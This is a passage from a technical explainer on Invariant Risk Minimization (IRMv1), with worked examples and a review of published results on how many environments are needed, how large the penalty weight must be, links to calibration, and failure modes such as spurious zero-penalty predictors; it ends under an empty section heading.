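In the running example, these are two ellipses in the plane. The ellipse for s = 10 lies inside the one for s = 20 and touches it at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The ERM rule lies outside the smaller ellipse and inside the larger one, so its slopes have opposite signs.

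The shared zeros are two separate points. Halfway between them, at (1/2, 0), the sum of squared slopes is 125, so the penalty is not convex even though each risk is. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the set of shared zeros in higher dimensions can also consist of several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor.

The intersection can also be large. Apart from special cases, each environment removes at most one dimension. With 20 inputs and three environments, the predictors with zero penalty near a typical solution therefore form a family of at least 17 dimensions. By Theorem 4, all of them are invariant across those three environments. Only the risk term selects among them, and it does not inherently favor stable inputs.

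Even in two dimensions the ellipses may meet at a predictor that uses the spurious input. This is what happens in the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, where inputs and label are all +1 or −1. They include a derivation by Léon Bottou, another of IRM's inventors, that finds the zeros by hand. Let m be the average product of the first input and the label, and n_e that of the second input and the label. The condition for v = (v₁, v₂) is

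$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + 2\,m\,n_e\,v_1 v_2 = m\,v_1 + n_e\,v_2.$$

Subtracting the equations of two environments leaves 2m·v₁v₂ = v₂. If v₂ = 0, then v₁ is 0 or m, which gives the zero predictor and the stable rule. If v₂ is not zero, then

$$v_1 = \frac{1}{2m}, \qquad v_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4m^2}}.$$

These extra zeros exist when m² is greater than ½, which means the first input agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time or less than about 15%. At 90% agreement, m is 0.8 and the extra zeros are (0.625, 0.331) and (0.625, −0.331). The first is the overconfident predictor that did worse than ERM in the reversed environment. The extra zeros do not depend on n_e, so adding more environments of this kind would not remove them.

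One remedy is to require equal risks as well as zero slopes. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that, among linear predictors in the two-bit example, only the zero predictor and the stable rule meet both conditions. This remedy does not work in general. In the running example, it would reject the X1 rule because its risks, 10 and 20, differ.

### How many environments are enough

Theorem 4 covers only the environments included in the test. Another result, Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues, extends invariance from the training environments to all environments. It assumes that the target is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus independent noise with mean zero. It also assumes that the inputs are a linear mixture of those variables and others, and that some linear map can recover the stable variables from the inputs. The other variables may be related to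 the noise in any way. Under these assumptions there is one correct predictor, v*.

The proof builds on the fact that all the gradients at an invariant v lie in the null space of Φ. If Φ has rank r, that null space has d − r dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the training environments are diverse enough for the gradients at any v other than v* to span more than d − r dimensions. Those gradients cannot fit in the null space, so v must be v*. They name this assumption *linear general position*, and it includes a minimum number of environments:

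$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs at least 13 environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem for rank 1, the form used with the dummy multiplier, which requires at least 40 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

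Theorem 9 does not cover the running example, which has two inputs and would need at least four environments. Adding environments that differ only in s would not help, because the gradient at the zero predictor is (−2s, −4s), which has the same direction for every s, and general position requires two independent directions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that general position fails only for a set of Gram matrices with measure zero, but an example in which a single quantity varies can lie entirely within such a set. The calculation by hand still shows that the X1 rule is the only useful invariant predictor, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

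Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing connects the rank r in Theorem 9 to the objective that IRM minimizes. In their view, the theorem motivates the method but guarantees nothing about its solution. They add that the requirement grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for images, even if only a few hidden variables generate the images.

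Rosenfeld and colleagues analyze classification with labels +1 and −1 and Gaussian hidden features whose means depend on the label. For some features, these means are the same in every environment, while for d_e "environmental" features they vary between environments. The inputs are a linear function of all the features. They prove that, barring degenerate cases, the IRM problem has the stable predictor as its solution if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

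A simple construction shows the failure below that threshold. The best coefficient on a single Gaussian feature depends only on the ratio of its mean to its variance. With no more environments than environmental features, and linearly independent means, some weighted sum of environmental features has the same ratio in every training environment. A single classifier is then optimal in all of them, so the full constraint holds and the slopes are zero. The sum also carries information about the label, so adding it to the stable features lowers the risk and makes the result a better solution to the IRM problem. In a new environment, the ratio can be quite different. For example, if an image dataset has three environments and a hundred environmental features, the exact IRM solution uses some of the features it was supposed to discard.

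### Large penalty weights and gradient descent

Training uses a finite λ, but Arjovsky and colleagues state that, as λ grows without limit, the solutions of the penalized problem tend to solutions of the IRM problem with a linear classifier. In the running example, the X1 rule has an objective of 30 at every λ, so the best predictor's objective is at most 30. Its risk is therefore at most 30, and its sum of squared slopes is at most 30/λ. As λ grows, the best predictor must approach a predictor with zero slopes. It cannot approach the zero predictor, whose risk is 60, so it tends to (1, 0). It does not reach (1, 0) at any finite λ, because the penalty is flat at that point and a small positive coefficient on X2 lowers the risk.

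This argument concerns the best predictor overall, and gradient descent may not find it. With λ fixed at 10,000, the objective has a local minimum near (0.15, −0.07), where the total risk is about 59.6. Any path from the zero predictor to the neighbourhood of the X1 rule, the correct invariant solution, crosses a ridge where the objective reaches about 67. Gradient descent with small steps only lowers the objective, so if it starts at the zero predictor, where the objective is 60, it cannot cross that ridge and ends with a model that has almost no predictive power.

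Kamath and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in the two-bit example, where standard optimizers sometimes stopped at local minima. They computed the solutions by listing all the stationary points instead.

### Nonlinear representations

One part of the theory still holds when Φ is a neural network. Kamath and colleagues prove that using a single multiplier is equivalent to using a linear classifier, and this is true for any Φ. If a linear classifier is optimal, then no multiple of it does better, so the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero at 1.0. Conversely, if a predictor has zero slope there, it can be used as the only feature, and the best coefficient on it is 1.0.

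The step from training environments to all environments does not carry over to nonlinear networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible networks, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. In his thesis, Arjovsky assumes such a condition and proves that invariance then extends to all environments if the number of training environments exceeds q/p, where q is the number of parameters and p the number of features. IRMv1 has one feature per output, so the result would require more than a million training environments for a network with a million parameters and one output. He describes the result as mostly illustrative.

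He also proves a more encouraging theorem for a binary label with a hidden discrete cause and a hidden binary effect. The input may be any invertible function of the cause and effect. Two environments are enough to force the representation to discard the effect, except for special pairs of noise levels. But the theorem requires the full invariance constraint, which zero slopes do not guarantee.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar gap between full invariance and zero slopes. They considered a family of environments with finitely many inputs and labels, whose distributions vary analytically (roughly, as a convergent power series) with some parameters. Full invariance in almost any two of these environments extends to the whole family. Their proof that zero slopes also extend to the whole family needs infinitely many training environments, enough to fill a region of nonzero size in the parameter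 space.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that has a small penalty but can fail in a new environment. They place a ball around the mean of the environmental features in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. The representation passes on only the stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, and the classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose. This predictor is identical to the stable one on nearly all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. If a test environment's mean is far from all the training means, almost all its data falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. It then misclassifies more than 97% of the examples, apart from a small correction, if the environmental features there are associated strongly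 enough with the wrong label. A sufficiently flexible network can switch behaviour between regions in this way, but a linear map cannot.

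## Simulated regressions: penalty weight and scale

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true coefficients, so we can measure directly how much weight a trained model gives to the spurious inputs instead of inferring it from test accuracy.

### The 2019 simulations

Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the running example to 10 causal inputs, which help to produce the target, and 10 non-causal inputs, which the target helps to produce. Three either-or choices gave eight set-ups:

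- The model saw the inputs as they were, or scrambled by an orthogonal matrix so that each observed input was a mixture of causal and non-causal ones.
- A hidden 10-dimensional variable influenced both the inputs and the target, or had no effect.
- The noise that changed between environments was the noise in the target, or the noise in the non-causal inputs.

The changing noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, 2 or 5 in the three environments, each of which supplied 1,000 samples.

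*Invariant Risk Minimization* compared IRMv1 with ERM and with invariant causal prediction, an older method that searches for a subset of the inputs whose regression leaves errors with the same distribution in every environment. After undoing any scrambling, it measured the average squared error of the causal weights and the size of the non-causal weights, which should be zero. IRMv1 had the most accurate weights of both kinds in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, so its non-causal weights were small but its causal weights were far off. The set-ups put this method at a disadvantage, because even the correct subset fails its test when the noise in the target changes between environments, and no subset is correct when the inputs are scrambled.

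Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the result. First, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on the environment with standard deviation 5. If the target noise varies across environments, low risk in that environment is a poor criterion for choosing λ. In the running example, this environment corresponds to s = 25, where the X1 rule has a risk of 25 and the ERM rule has a risk of 0.98. A search that included λ = 0 would select ERM, so success depends on which values of λ the search covers. Second, the size of the true coefficients is unclear. The paper describes them as Gaussian, but *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports that the original experiments set them all to 1.

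### How fast the spurious weight fades

At any finite λ, IRMv1 leaves some weight on X2 in the running example, and we can work out how much. Let the prediction be a·X1 + b·X2, with a near 1 and b small. The total risk is then about 30 − 60b. The slope at noise level s is 2(s·t + b²), where t = a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b, so the penalty is

$$4\big[(10t + b^2)^2 + (20t + b^2)^2\big].$$

For a given b, training can adjust a to make t whatever suits it best. The best value is t = −0.06b², which requires lowering a to about 1 − 2.06b², and the penalty that remains is 0.8b⁴. The objective is therefore roughly

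$$30 - 60b + 0.8\,\lambda\, b^4,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b \approx \left(\frac{18.75}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The table checks this against direct minimization of the full objective.

| λ | b from the cube-root formula | a and b from direct minimization | Total risk at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.266 | 0.918 and 0.235 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.123 | 0.977 and 0.115 | 23.8 |
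| 100,000 | 0.057 | 0.994 and 0.055 | 26.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.999 and 0.026 | 28.5 |

The formula gives slightly high values because it omits a term of about 62b² from the risk. Halving the leftover weight requires multiplying λ by eight, and reducing it to a tenth requires multiplying λ by a thousand.

The effect of the remaining weight on X2 depends on the size of the disturbance. With s = 10, when the variance of the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 100, the solution at λ = 10,000 has a risk of 9.2, a little better than the X1 rule's 10. At a variance of 10,000, its risk is 141, compared with 10 for the X1 rule and about 8,800 for ERM. If X2 is set to a million, the prediction is off by about 115,000. So no finite λ gives the finite worst-case risk that motivated the method, though a large λ removes most of the damage from moderate disturbances.

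The cube root is specific to this example. It arises because the two ellipses of zero slope touch at (1, 0) without crossing, so a predictor can move some way along their common tangent while both slopes stay close to zero. The ellipses touch because X1 and the noise in Y have the same variance in each environment. If X1 instead has variance 10 in both environments, while the noise in Y still has variance 10 and 20, the ellipses cross at (1, 0). The smallest attainable penalty is then about 200b², and the leftover weight near the X1 rule is 0.15/λ, or 0.000015 at λ = 10,000.

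Ellipses that cross at one point must also meet at another, which here is near (−0.11, 1). The predictor at that point relies on X2, has zero slope in both environments and has a total risk of about 2.3. At large λ, its objective value is lower than that of the X1 rule. A fast decline in the spurious weight is therefore not evidence that the environments are diverse enough to identify the right predictor.

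### Shrinkage without a cut-off

Wang, He and Cui study the same question for a family of invariance penalties. In their model, a feature's coefficient β is the product of two trainable weights, and ordinary weight decay of strength μ acts on both. They expand the objective in powers of the two weights around zero, where the model ignores the feature.

The lowest power in the penalty determines what a rising λ does. A quadratic penalty term changes the curvature at zero, and once it is strong enough, zero becomes a stable resting point and the feature disappears. A quartic term leaves that curvature alone and only makes large coefficients more expensive. With one penalty of each kind, of strengths λ₂ and λ₄, the coefficient at the end of training is

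$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(0,\; |c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here c measures how well the feature predicts the target, m is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and γ is how strongly the feature varies between environments. In one test case, c = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2. Without a penalty, the coefficient is 0.133. The quadratic penalty sets it to zero at λ₂ = 1.05. The quartic penalty reduces it to 0.003 at λ₄ = 100, but never to zero.

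IRMv1 is grouped with the quartic penalties. Its expansion has terms in β², β³ and β⁴, which are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights because β is a product of two weights. No term is quadratic in the weights, so the theory predicts that the coefficient shrinks gradually rather than reaching zero at some finite λ. The coefficient in the running example does shrink gradually, but not at the predicted rate. A leading β² term should make it fall like 1/λ, as it does where the ellipses cross. In the cube-root case it falls more slowly because a second, stable feature can adjust to cancel part of the penalty.

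The first test of complete training paths used one stable feature, one shortcut (a spurious feature) and four pure-noise features in four training environments. The shortcut's link to the label varied around 0.8, and the test environments reversed its sign. Wang, He and Cui trained the two-weight model at many penalty strengths, with 256 or 8,192 samples per environment and five random seeds. Penalties that match the average features across environments removed the shortcut at a finite strength, as predicted. Several quartic penalties shrank its coefficient gradually. IRMv1 followed the irregular path mentioned earlier, so its leading term is a guide only when the coefficient is small. Across the methods, penalties began to harm stable features at lower strengths with 256 samples than with 8,192.

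The same qualitative patterns appeared in networks with one and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, trained on the same data. The penalty strengths at which the changes happened depended on the architecture, as did the behaviour at large λ, so a λ tuned on a small model is unlikely to suit a deeper one.

The last test used MNIST images of handwritten digits. The models had to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 25% of the labels flipped, and the shortcut was a bright marker in the corner of the image. Wang, He and Cui scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The marker alone gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 in the training environments and 0.15 in the test environments, where its correlation with the label was reversed.

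When every environment contained the same digit images, ERM had a test AUC of 0.215. V-REx, which penalizes differences between the environments' risks, reached 0.735 at a penalty strength of 30,000. Its response to the marker was 0.6% of ERM's, and it could still recognize the digits, with an AUC of 0.974 on the unflipped labels. IRMv1 did worse, losing information about the digits earlier in its path. When each environment had its own digit images, V-REx reached a test AUC of only 0.545 at a strength of 1,000. The IRMv1 curve stops where its AUC on the unflipped labels fell to 0.55 or below, close to chance.

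The images show that a penalty can also destroy the stable feature, an effect the one-feature formula cannot capture. Part of this effect may come from the training procedure. Every run started from scratch and kept the penalty at full strength for all 2,000 updates, without the usual increase in λ during training, and a strong penalty early in training can hold a model near the zero predictor.

### Changing the size of the true coefficients

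Xiao and Madhyastha took four of the 2019 set-ups, those without scrambling, and changed only the size of the true weights. They drew every entry of the two weight matrices, from causal inputs to target and from target to non-causal inputs, from a Gaussian with mean zero and a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. The target is a sum over coordinates, so each true coefficient is a sum of entries. With ten entries per sum and the scale read as a standard deviation, a typical coefficient is about 1.1 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. (They describe the first case as putting 70% of the coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5, but a Gaussian centred on zero can put at most 24% there.)

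IRMv1 beat ERM in all four set-ups at the larger scale and lost to it in all four at the smaller scale. ERM trained by stochastic gradient descent matched the exact least-squares solution at both scales, so the change of scale did not cause a general optimization failure.

Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 does well when the true coefficients are close to the dummy classifier, which they describe as a vector of ones. This conflicts with the method's derivation, in which Φ can absorb any scale. If Y is 0.3·X1 plus noise, the rule "predict 0.3·X1" has a slope of exactly zero, just as the original X1 rule does, so something else must explain the result.

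A finite λ makes the method sensitive to the scale of Y. If every value of Y is multiplied by k and the inputs stay the same, the best predictor grows by a factor of k, the risk by k² and the penalty by k⁴, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by k². Recording Y in units ten times larger therefore divides the effective λ by 100. In the running example, a nominal λ of 10,000 then behaves like 100, and the leftover weight on X2, relative to the new scale of Y, rises from 0.115 to 0.46. Yoshida and Slavakis bound the squared slope by a constant times the total risk. For squared error, that constant is proportional to the mean square of the model's outputs, so a model with small outputs gets a small penalty whether or not it is invariant.

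But Xiao and Madhyastha did more than change units. They left the noise as it was and weakened both links, including the one that makes the non-causal inputs useful. The running example shows the effect with one causal and one non-causal input. If both links are multiplied by 0.316, Y is 0.316·X1 plus noise and X2 is 0.316·Y plus noise. ERM then gives weights of 0.13 on X1 and 1.90 on X2. The minimum of the IRMv1 objective at λ = 10,000 is at 0.37 and 0.08, much closer to the correct 0.316 and 0. At a large λ, the minimum is therefore still a better predictor than ERM's, so the finite penalty weight alone would not explain the reversal.

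Optimization is a more likely cause. With the original coefficients, the zero predictor has twice the total risk of the X1 rule, 60 against 30. With the weakened links, the risks are 33 and 30, so a run that stalls near zero has only slightly higher risk than the X1 rule. Its squared error on the causal weight would be 0.10, worse than ERM's 0.036. Xiao and Madhyastha raise local minima and a poorly tuned λ as possible causes, and point to an independent replication, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Its author asked readers for settings that would make training stable, and found no principled way to decide from the training environments alone when to stop.

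Choosing λ is also harder at the small scale. Validation by risk barely distinguishes the correct rule from the zero predictor when their risks differ by 10%, and it may still favour a model that uses X2.

Because the true coefficients are known, one could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the IRMv1 objective at the true coefficients with its value at the trained model. If it is lower at the true coefficients, the optimizer failed to find a better solution. If it is lower at the trained model, the true coefficients do not minimize the objective at that λ. Xiao and Madhyastha do not report this comparison, so their result shows that the method was fragile as they ran it but does not identify the cause.

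## What the penalty measures in classification

In regression, changing the units of the target changes the effective penalty weight. Class labels have no units, so classification avoids this problem. The slope is also easier to interpret in classification, because its sign shows whether the model is, on balance, overconfident or underconfident.

### The slope in closed form

Take two classes, labelled y = 0 and y = 1. For each input the model outputs one number f, the *logit*, and the logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into the probability of class 1. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of ln 3, about 1.10, means 75%. The cross-entropy of one example, which for two classes also goes by the name of logistic loss, is log(1 + e^f) − y·f. Multiplying f by w, differentiating with respect to w and setting w = 1.0 gives the slope:

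$$\text{slope}^e = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X^e)\,\big(\sigma(f(X^e)) - Y^e\big)\big]$$

Each example contributes the error in its predicted probability multiplied by its logit. A correctly classified example contributes a negative amount, which is never below −0.28 and approaches zero as the logit's magnitude grows. A misclassified example contributes a positive amount that grows roughly in proportion to the logit's magnitude. A logit of 5 in favour of the wrong class contributes 4.97, and at least 18 correctly classified examples are needed to offset it.

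With K classes, the model outputs the logits z₁, ..., z_K, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities p_k = e^(z_k)/Σ_j e^(z_j). The same differentiation gives

$$\text{slope}^e = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k z_k - z_Y\Big].$$

The sum is the average logit the correct class would have if the model's probabilities were right, and z_Y is the correct class's actual logit. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the slope.

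Both formulas need only the logits and the labels, but most code does not use the formulas. The sample program by Arjovsky and colleagues creates the dummy multiplier as a variable, computes the slope by automatic differentiation, and then differentiates the squared slope to update the network. With the closed form, the slope can be written directly into the loss, so one round of differentiation is enough. Differentiating twice gives the same result and is convenient because it works for any differentiable loss without a new formula.

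### Zero slope and the best temperature

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct a trained classifier whose probabilities are too extreme or too cautious, by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. The dummy multiplier is 1/T. Since cross-entropy is convex in the multiplier, a zero slope means no other temperature would lower the risk. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero exactly when the best temperature is 1 in every training environment.

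A positive slope means the model is overconfident and a higher temperature would help, while a negative slope means the opposite. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) similarly describes the penalty as capturing how much a representation can improve by "locally scaling itself".

Changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest logit, so the slope is not directly related to accuracy. The slope affects the choice of features only through confidence. If a feature is more reliable in one environment than in another, a model that relies on it alone cannot have the right level of confidence in both.

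### Full calibration is a stronger condition

A classifier is *calibrated* in an environment if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so 70% of the examples given a 70% probability of class 1 belong to class 1. A calibrated classifier has zero slope, because the errors σ(f) − y average to zero at each value of the logit. A classifier with zero slope can still be miscalibrated, because the slope is a single average of the errors, weighted by the logit, and overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another.

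The two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues also has a logistic version. The first input matches the label 95% of the time in both training environments, while the second matches it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. One predictor with zero slope in both environments has a logit whose sign always matches the first input and whose magnitude is 4.98 when the inputs agree and 0.90 when they disagree. The table compares the predictor's confidence with how often it is right.

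| Inputs | Model's confidence | Frequency, 90% environment | Frequency, 80% environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| disagree | 71.2% | 67.9% | 82.6% |

In the 90% environment, an error of 0.1 percentage points when the inputs agree offsets an error of 3.3 points when they disagree, because agreement is six times as common and its logit is more than five times as large. This predictor also has a lower training risk than the stable rule. According to Kamath and colleagues, such predictors exist under logistic loss when the first input matches the label more than about 92% of the time. The threshold for squared error was about 85%.

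Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose requiring full calibration in every environment instead. They give the example of a classifier that assigns a 90% probability of illness to certain patients, of whom 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The same output means different things in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on something unstable. They prove that a classifier calibrated in all training environments is invariant, meaning that each output value has the same label frequency in all of them. Conversely, an invariant classifier's output can be transformed to be calibrated in all of them without increasing its squared error. For linear classifiers on Gaussian features, they also prove that calibration removes all spurious features if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features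 and the environments are diverse enough.

Their training penalty makes the difference from IRMv1 easy to see. Let r_i be the model's confidence in its prediction for example i, and let c_i be 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In each environment, with m examples, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j),$$

where k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two confidence levels are. The squared slope for two classes has exactly this form, with k replaced by |f_i|·|f_j|. That product is positive for every pair with nonzero logits, however different their confidence, so errors at different levels can cancel. Wald and colleagues use a kernel from a richer class, called universal, with which the penalty is zero only under perfect calibration. In the two-bit example, this leaves only the stable rule and the constant predictor.

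Wald and colleagues tested whether calibration can guide model selection by training 300 networks on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature. They trained 100 networks each with ERM, IRMv1 and their own penalty, then measured each network's expected calibration error and IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Its correlation with accuracy in the test environment, where the link between colour and label is reversed, was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

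Calibration also helped models that were not first trained with IRMv1. On satellite images, fine-tuning with the calibration penalty raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 31% to 42% for models trained with IRM, and from 33% to 44% for models trained with ERM. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, it raised accuracy by 9 points for ERM models and only 3 points for IRM models.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, note that invariance alone does not require calibration. If the true frequency is 0.1 above the predicted probability in every environment, the model is miscalibrated, but a given prediction still corresponds to the same true frequency in each one. They therefore treat a small variance in calibration error between environments as a sign of invariance. This measure is rough because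 two environments can have the same average error even when the errors occur at quite different confidence levels.

On Colored MNIST, a larger λ in IRMv1 improved calibration in the reversed environment. This pattern did not hold on three benchmarks whose environments differ in digit rotation, picture style or photograph source. The variance of the calibration error averaged 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM across these benchmarks, and it was higher for IRMv1 on all three. A variant of IRMv1 that also penalizes the variance of the model's outputs reduced the average to 9.4. The average test accuracies were close, at 78.1% for IRMv1, 77.4% for ERM and 76.8% for the variant.

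A model can also be well calibrated without using its inputs. Wald and colleagues point out that always predicting the label's overall frequency gives perfect calibration in a single environment. A low calibration error is therefore informative only if the model also predicts well.

### A stable feature against a spurious one

How strongly the penalty acts on a spurious feature can be worked out by hand. Suppose that both labels are equally common and that a feature with values +1 and −1 points to the correct label with probability p. A model that uses only this feature outputs the logit +m or −m. It gives a probability of σ(m) to the label the feature points to, and its slope is

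$$m\,(\sigma(m) - p).$$

The slope is zero at m = 0 and otherwise only when the model's confidence σ(m) equals the feature's reliability p. This happens at the logit m = ln(p/(1 − p)).

In Colored MNIST, assuming perfect digit recognition, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly with probability 0.75 in both training environments, because a quarter of the labels were flipped. Colour predicts the label correctly with probability 0.9 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other, and 0.1 in the test environment.

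For shape, a logit of m = ln 3 gives zero slope in both environments. For colour, the best logit on the pooled data is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735, which corresponds to 85% confidence. This confidence is too low in the first environment, where the slope is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.9) = −0.087, and too high in the second, where the slope is +0.087. The best temperatures are 0.79 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. ERM uses both features and adds their logits.

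| Rule | Slope, colour 0.9 | Slope, colour 0.8 | Penalty | Total training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always logit 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| shape, m = ln 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.562 |
| colour, m = 1.735 | −0.087 | +0.087 | 0.0150 | 0.845 | 1.724 |
| both features (ERM) | −0.058 | +0.058 | 0.0067 | 0.709 | 1.381 |

The colour rule has a penalty of 0.015, and its training risk is 0.28 lower than that of the shape rule. The shape rule therefore has the lower objective only if λ exceeds 0.28/0.015, or about 19. Allowing the colour rule to readjust its logit raises this threshold to 19.5. For the shape rule to have a lower objective than the ERM rule, λ must exceed about 62. Adding shape to colour reduces the penalty by more than half even though the model still depends heavily on colour, so a smaller penalty does not necessarily mean less reliance on a spurious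 feature.

The penalty is small because it squares small slopes. The colour rule's confidence is off by 5 percentage points in each environment, and choosing the best temperature for each would lower the risks by 0.011 and 0.009. If the reliability of colour were 0.875 and 0.825 in the two environments, the slopes would halve, the penalty would fall to a quarter, and the threshold would rise from 19 to 74.

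The classifier still uses colour slightly when λ is above the threshold. Near the shape rule, a small logit b on colour lowers the total risk by about 0.525b and, if the logit on shape adjusts to compensate, adds only about 0.0015b² to the penalty. For large λ, the remaining logit on colour is therefore about 180/λ. At λ = 10,000 it is about 0.02, compared with 1.735 under ERM. This helps explain the large penalty weights in published experiments. Choe and colleagues used 10,000, and Kamath and colleagues drew theirs from between 100 and 1,000,000.

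Choe and colleagues also varied the gap between the environments in Colored MNIST while keeping the average reliability of colour at 80%. Test accuracy was above chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and it rose as the gap widened until it was close to the 70.6% achieved by a network trained on images without colour. This agrees with the calculation, although a real network also has to learn the shapes and estimate the slopes from a finite sample.

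Label noise also affects how well the penalty distinguishes between models. If a model can classify every training example correctly, it can enlarge its logits until both the risk and the slope are almost zero in every environment, whichever features it uses. The penalty then hardly distinguishes between such models. When Choe and colleagues removed the label flips from Colored MNIST, ERM reached 92.7% accuracy in the reversed environment and IRMv1 91.0%, after twenty times the usual number of steps. A network without access to colour reached 97.9%. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference between the environments was too small relative to such a strong stable feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that label noise makes ERM more likely to rely on spurious features and that IRM is more robust to it in synthetic tasks. On real datasets with added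 label noise, they found no clear evidence that this robustness improved performance.

### One multiplier or one per class

With more than two classes, Arjovsky and colleagues still use a single scalar, whereas Choe and colleagues give each class its own multiplier, also fixed at 1, which produces one slope per class:

$$s_k^e = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[Y^e = k])\big]$$

The bracket 1[Y = k] equals 1 if the correct class is k and 0 otherwise. These K slopes add up to the slope for the single scalar. The scalar penalty squares their sum, whereas the per-class penalty adds their squares. If one class has a slope of 0.1, another −0.1 and the rest zero, the scalar penalty is 0 and the per-class penalty is 0.02. The per-class penalty can therefore detect a model that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, but it cannot detect errors that cancel within a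 class.

The two versions also differ in scale, so a value of λ tuned for one may not suit the other. For two classes with logits +f/2 and −f/2, each class has half the scalar slope, so the per-class penalty is half the scalar penalty. With K classes, the scalar penalty can be anywhere from zero to K times the per-class penalty.

Adding the same constant a to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities and the scalar slope unchanged. In the per-class version, however, it changes s_k by a times the difference between the average predicted probability of class k and its actual frequency. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different per-class penalties.

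Choe and colleagues tested the per-class version on Colored MNIST with 2, 5 and 10 classes, each with its own colour.

| Classes | ERM, test accuracy | IRMv1, training accuracy | IRMv1, test accuracy | Without colour, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6% | 71.4% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 82.2% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 83.4% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

IRMv1 beat ERM each time, but its test accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. With a quarter of the labels flipped, shape alone can predict only 75% of them, so training accuracies of 82% and 83% suggest that the networks still used colour. Choe and colleagues suspect that summing squared slopes over more classes weakens the penalty, perhaps because nothing adjusts the weight of each class. They did not run the scalar version, so the decline may be unrelated to the choice of multiplier.

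### The all-zero representation

A model that outputs the logit 0 for every input has zero slope whatever the labels are, because the slope multiplies every error by the logit. Suppose 90% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 60% in another. The model predicts 50% in both, so it is miscalibrated in both, and the best constant prediction differs between them. The slope doesn't detect this because multiplying a logit of 0 cannot change the predictions. Adding a constant to the logit would expose the problem, since a constant logit of ln 9 lowers the risk in the first environment from 0.693 to 0.325.

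IRMv1 training can end at a model that always outputs 0. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 by adding the weighted penalty to the risk. On three classification tasks, its risk on both training and test data was 0.69, or ln 2, which is the risk of such a model. ERM had training risks between 0.13 and 0.36 on the same tasks. With an augmented Lagrangian method, which handles the constraint differently, IRMv1 had training risks between 0.17 and 0.62, so the result depended on the optimization procedure as well as the penalty.

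Arjovsky et al. used the all-zero representation to warn that a linear multiplier can fail to detect that a predictor is not invariant. Later counterexamples by Kamath et al. and Rosenfeld et al. confirmed this.

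## Estimating the penalty from limited data

The earlier calculations used exact expectations for the slopes. A training program has to estimate them, usually from a new *minibatch*, a small random sample of its dataset, at each update. In ordinary training this causes no systematic error, because the expected value of a minibatch's average loss is the risk. But the IRMv1 penalty squares an average, and noise in that average makes its square too large on average.

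### The bias of a squared slope

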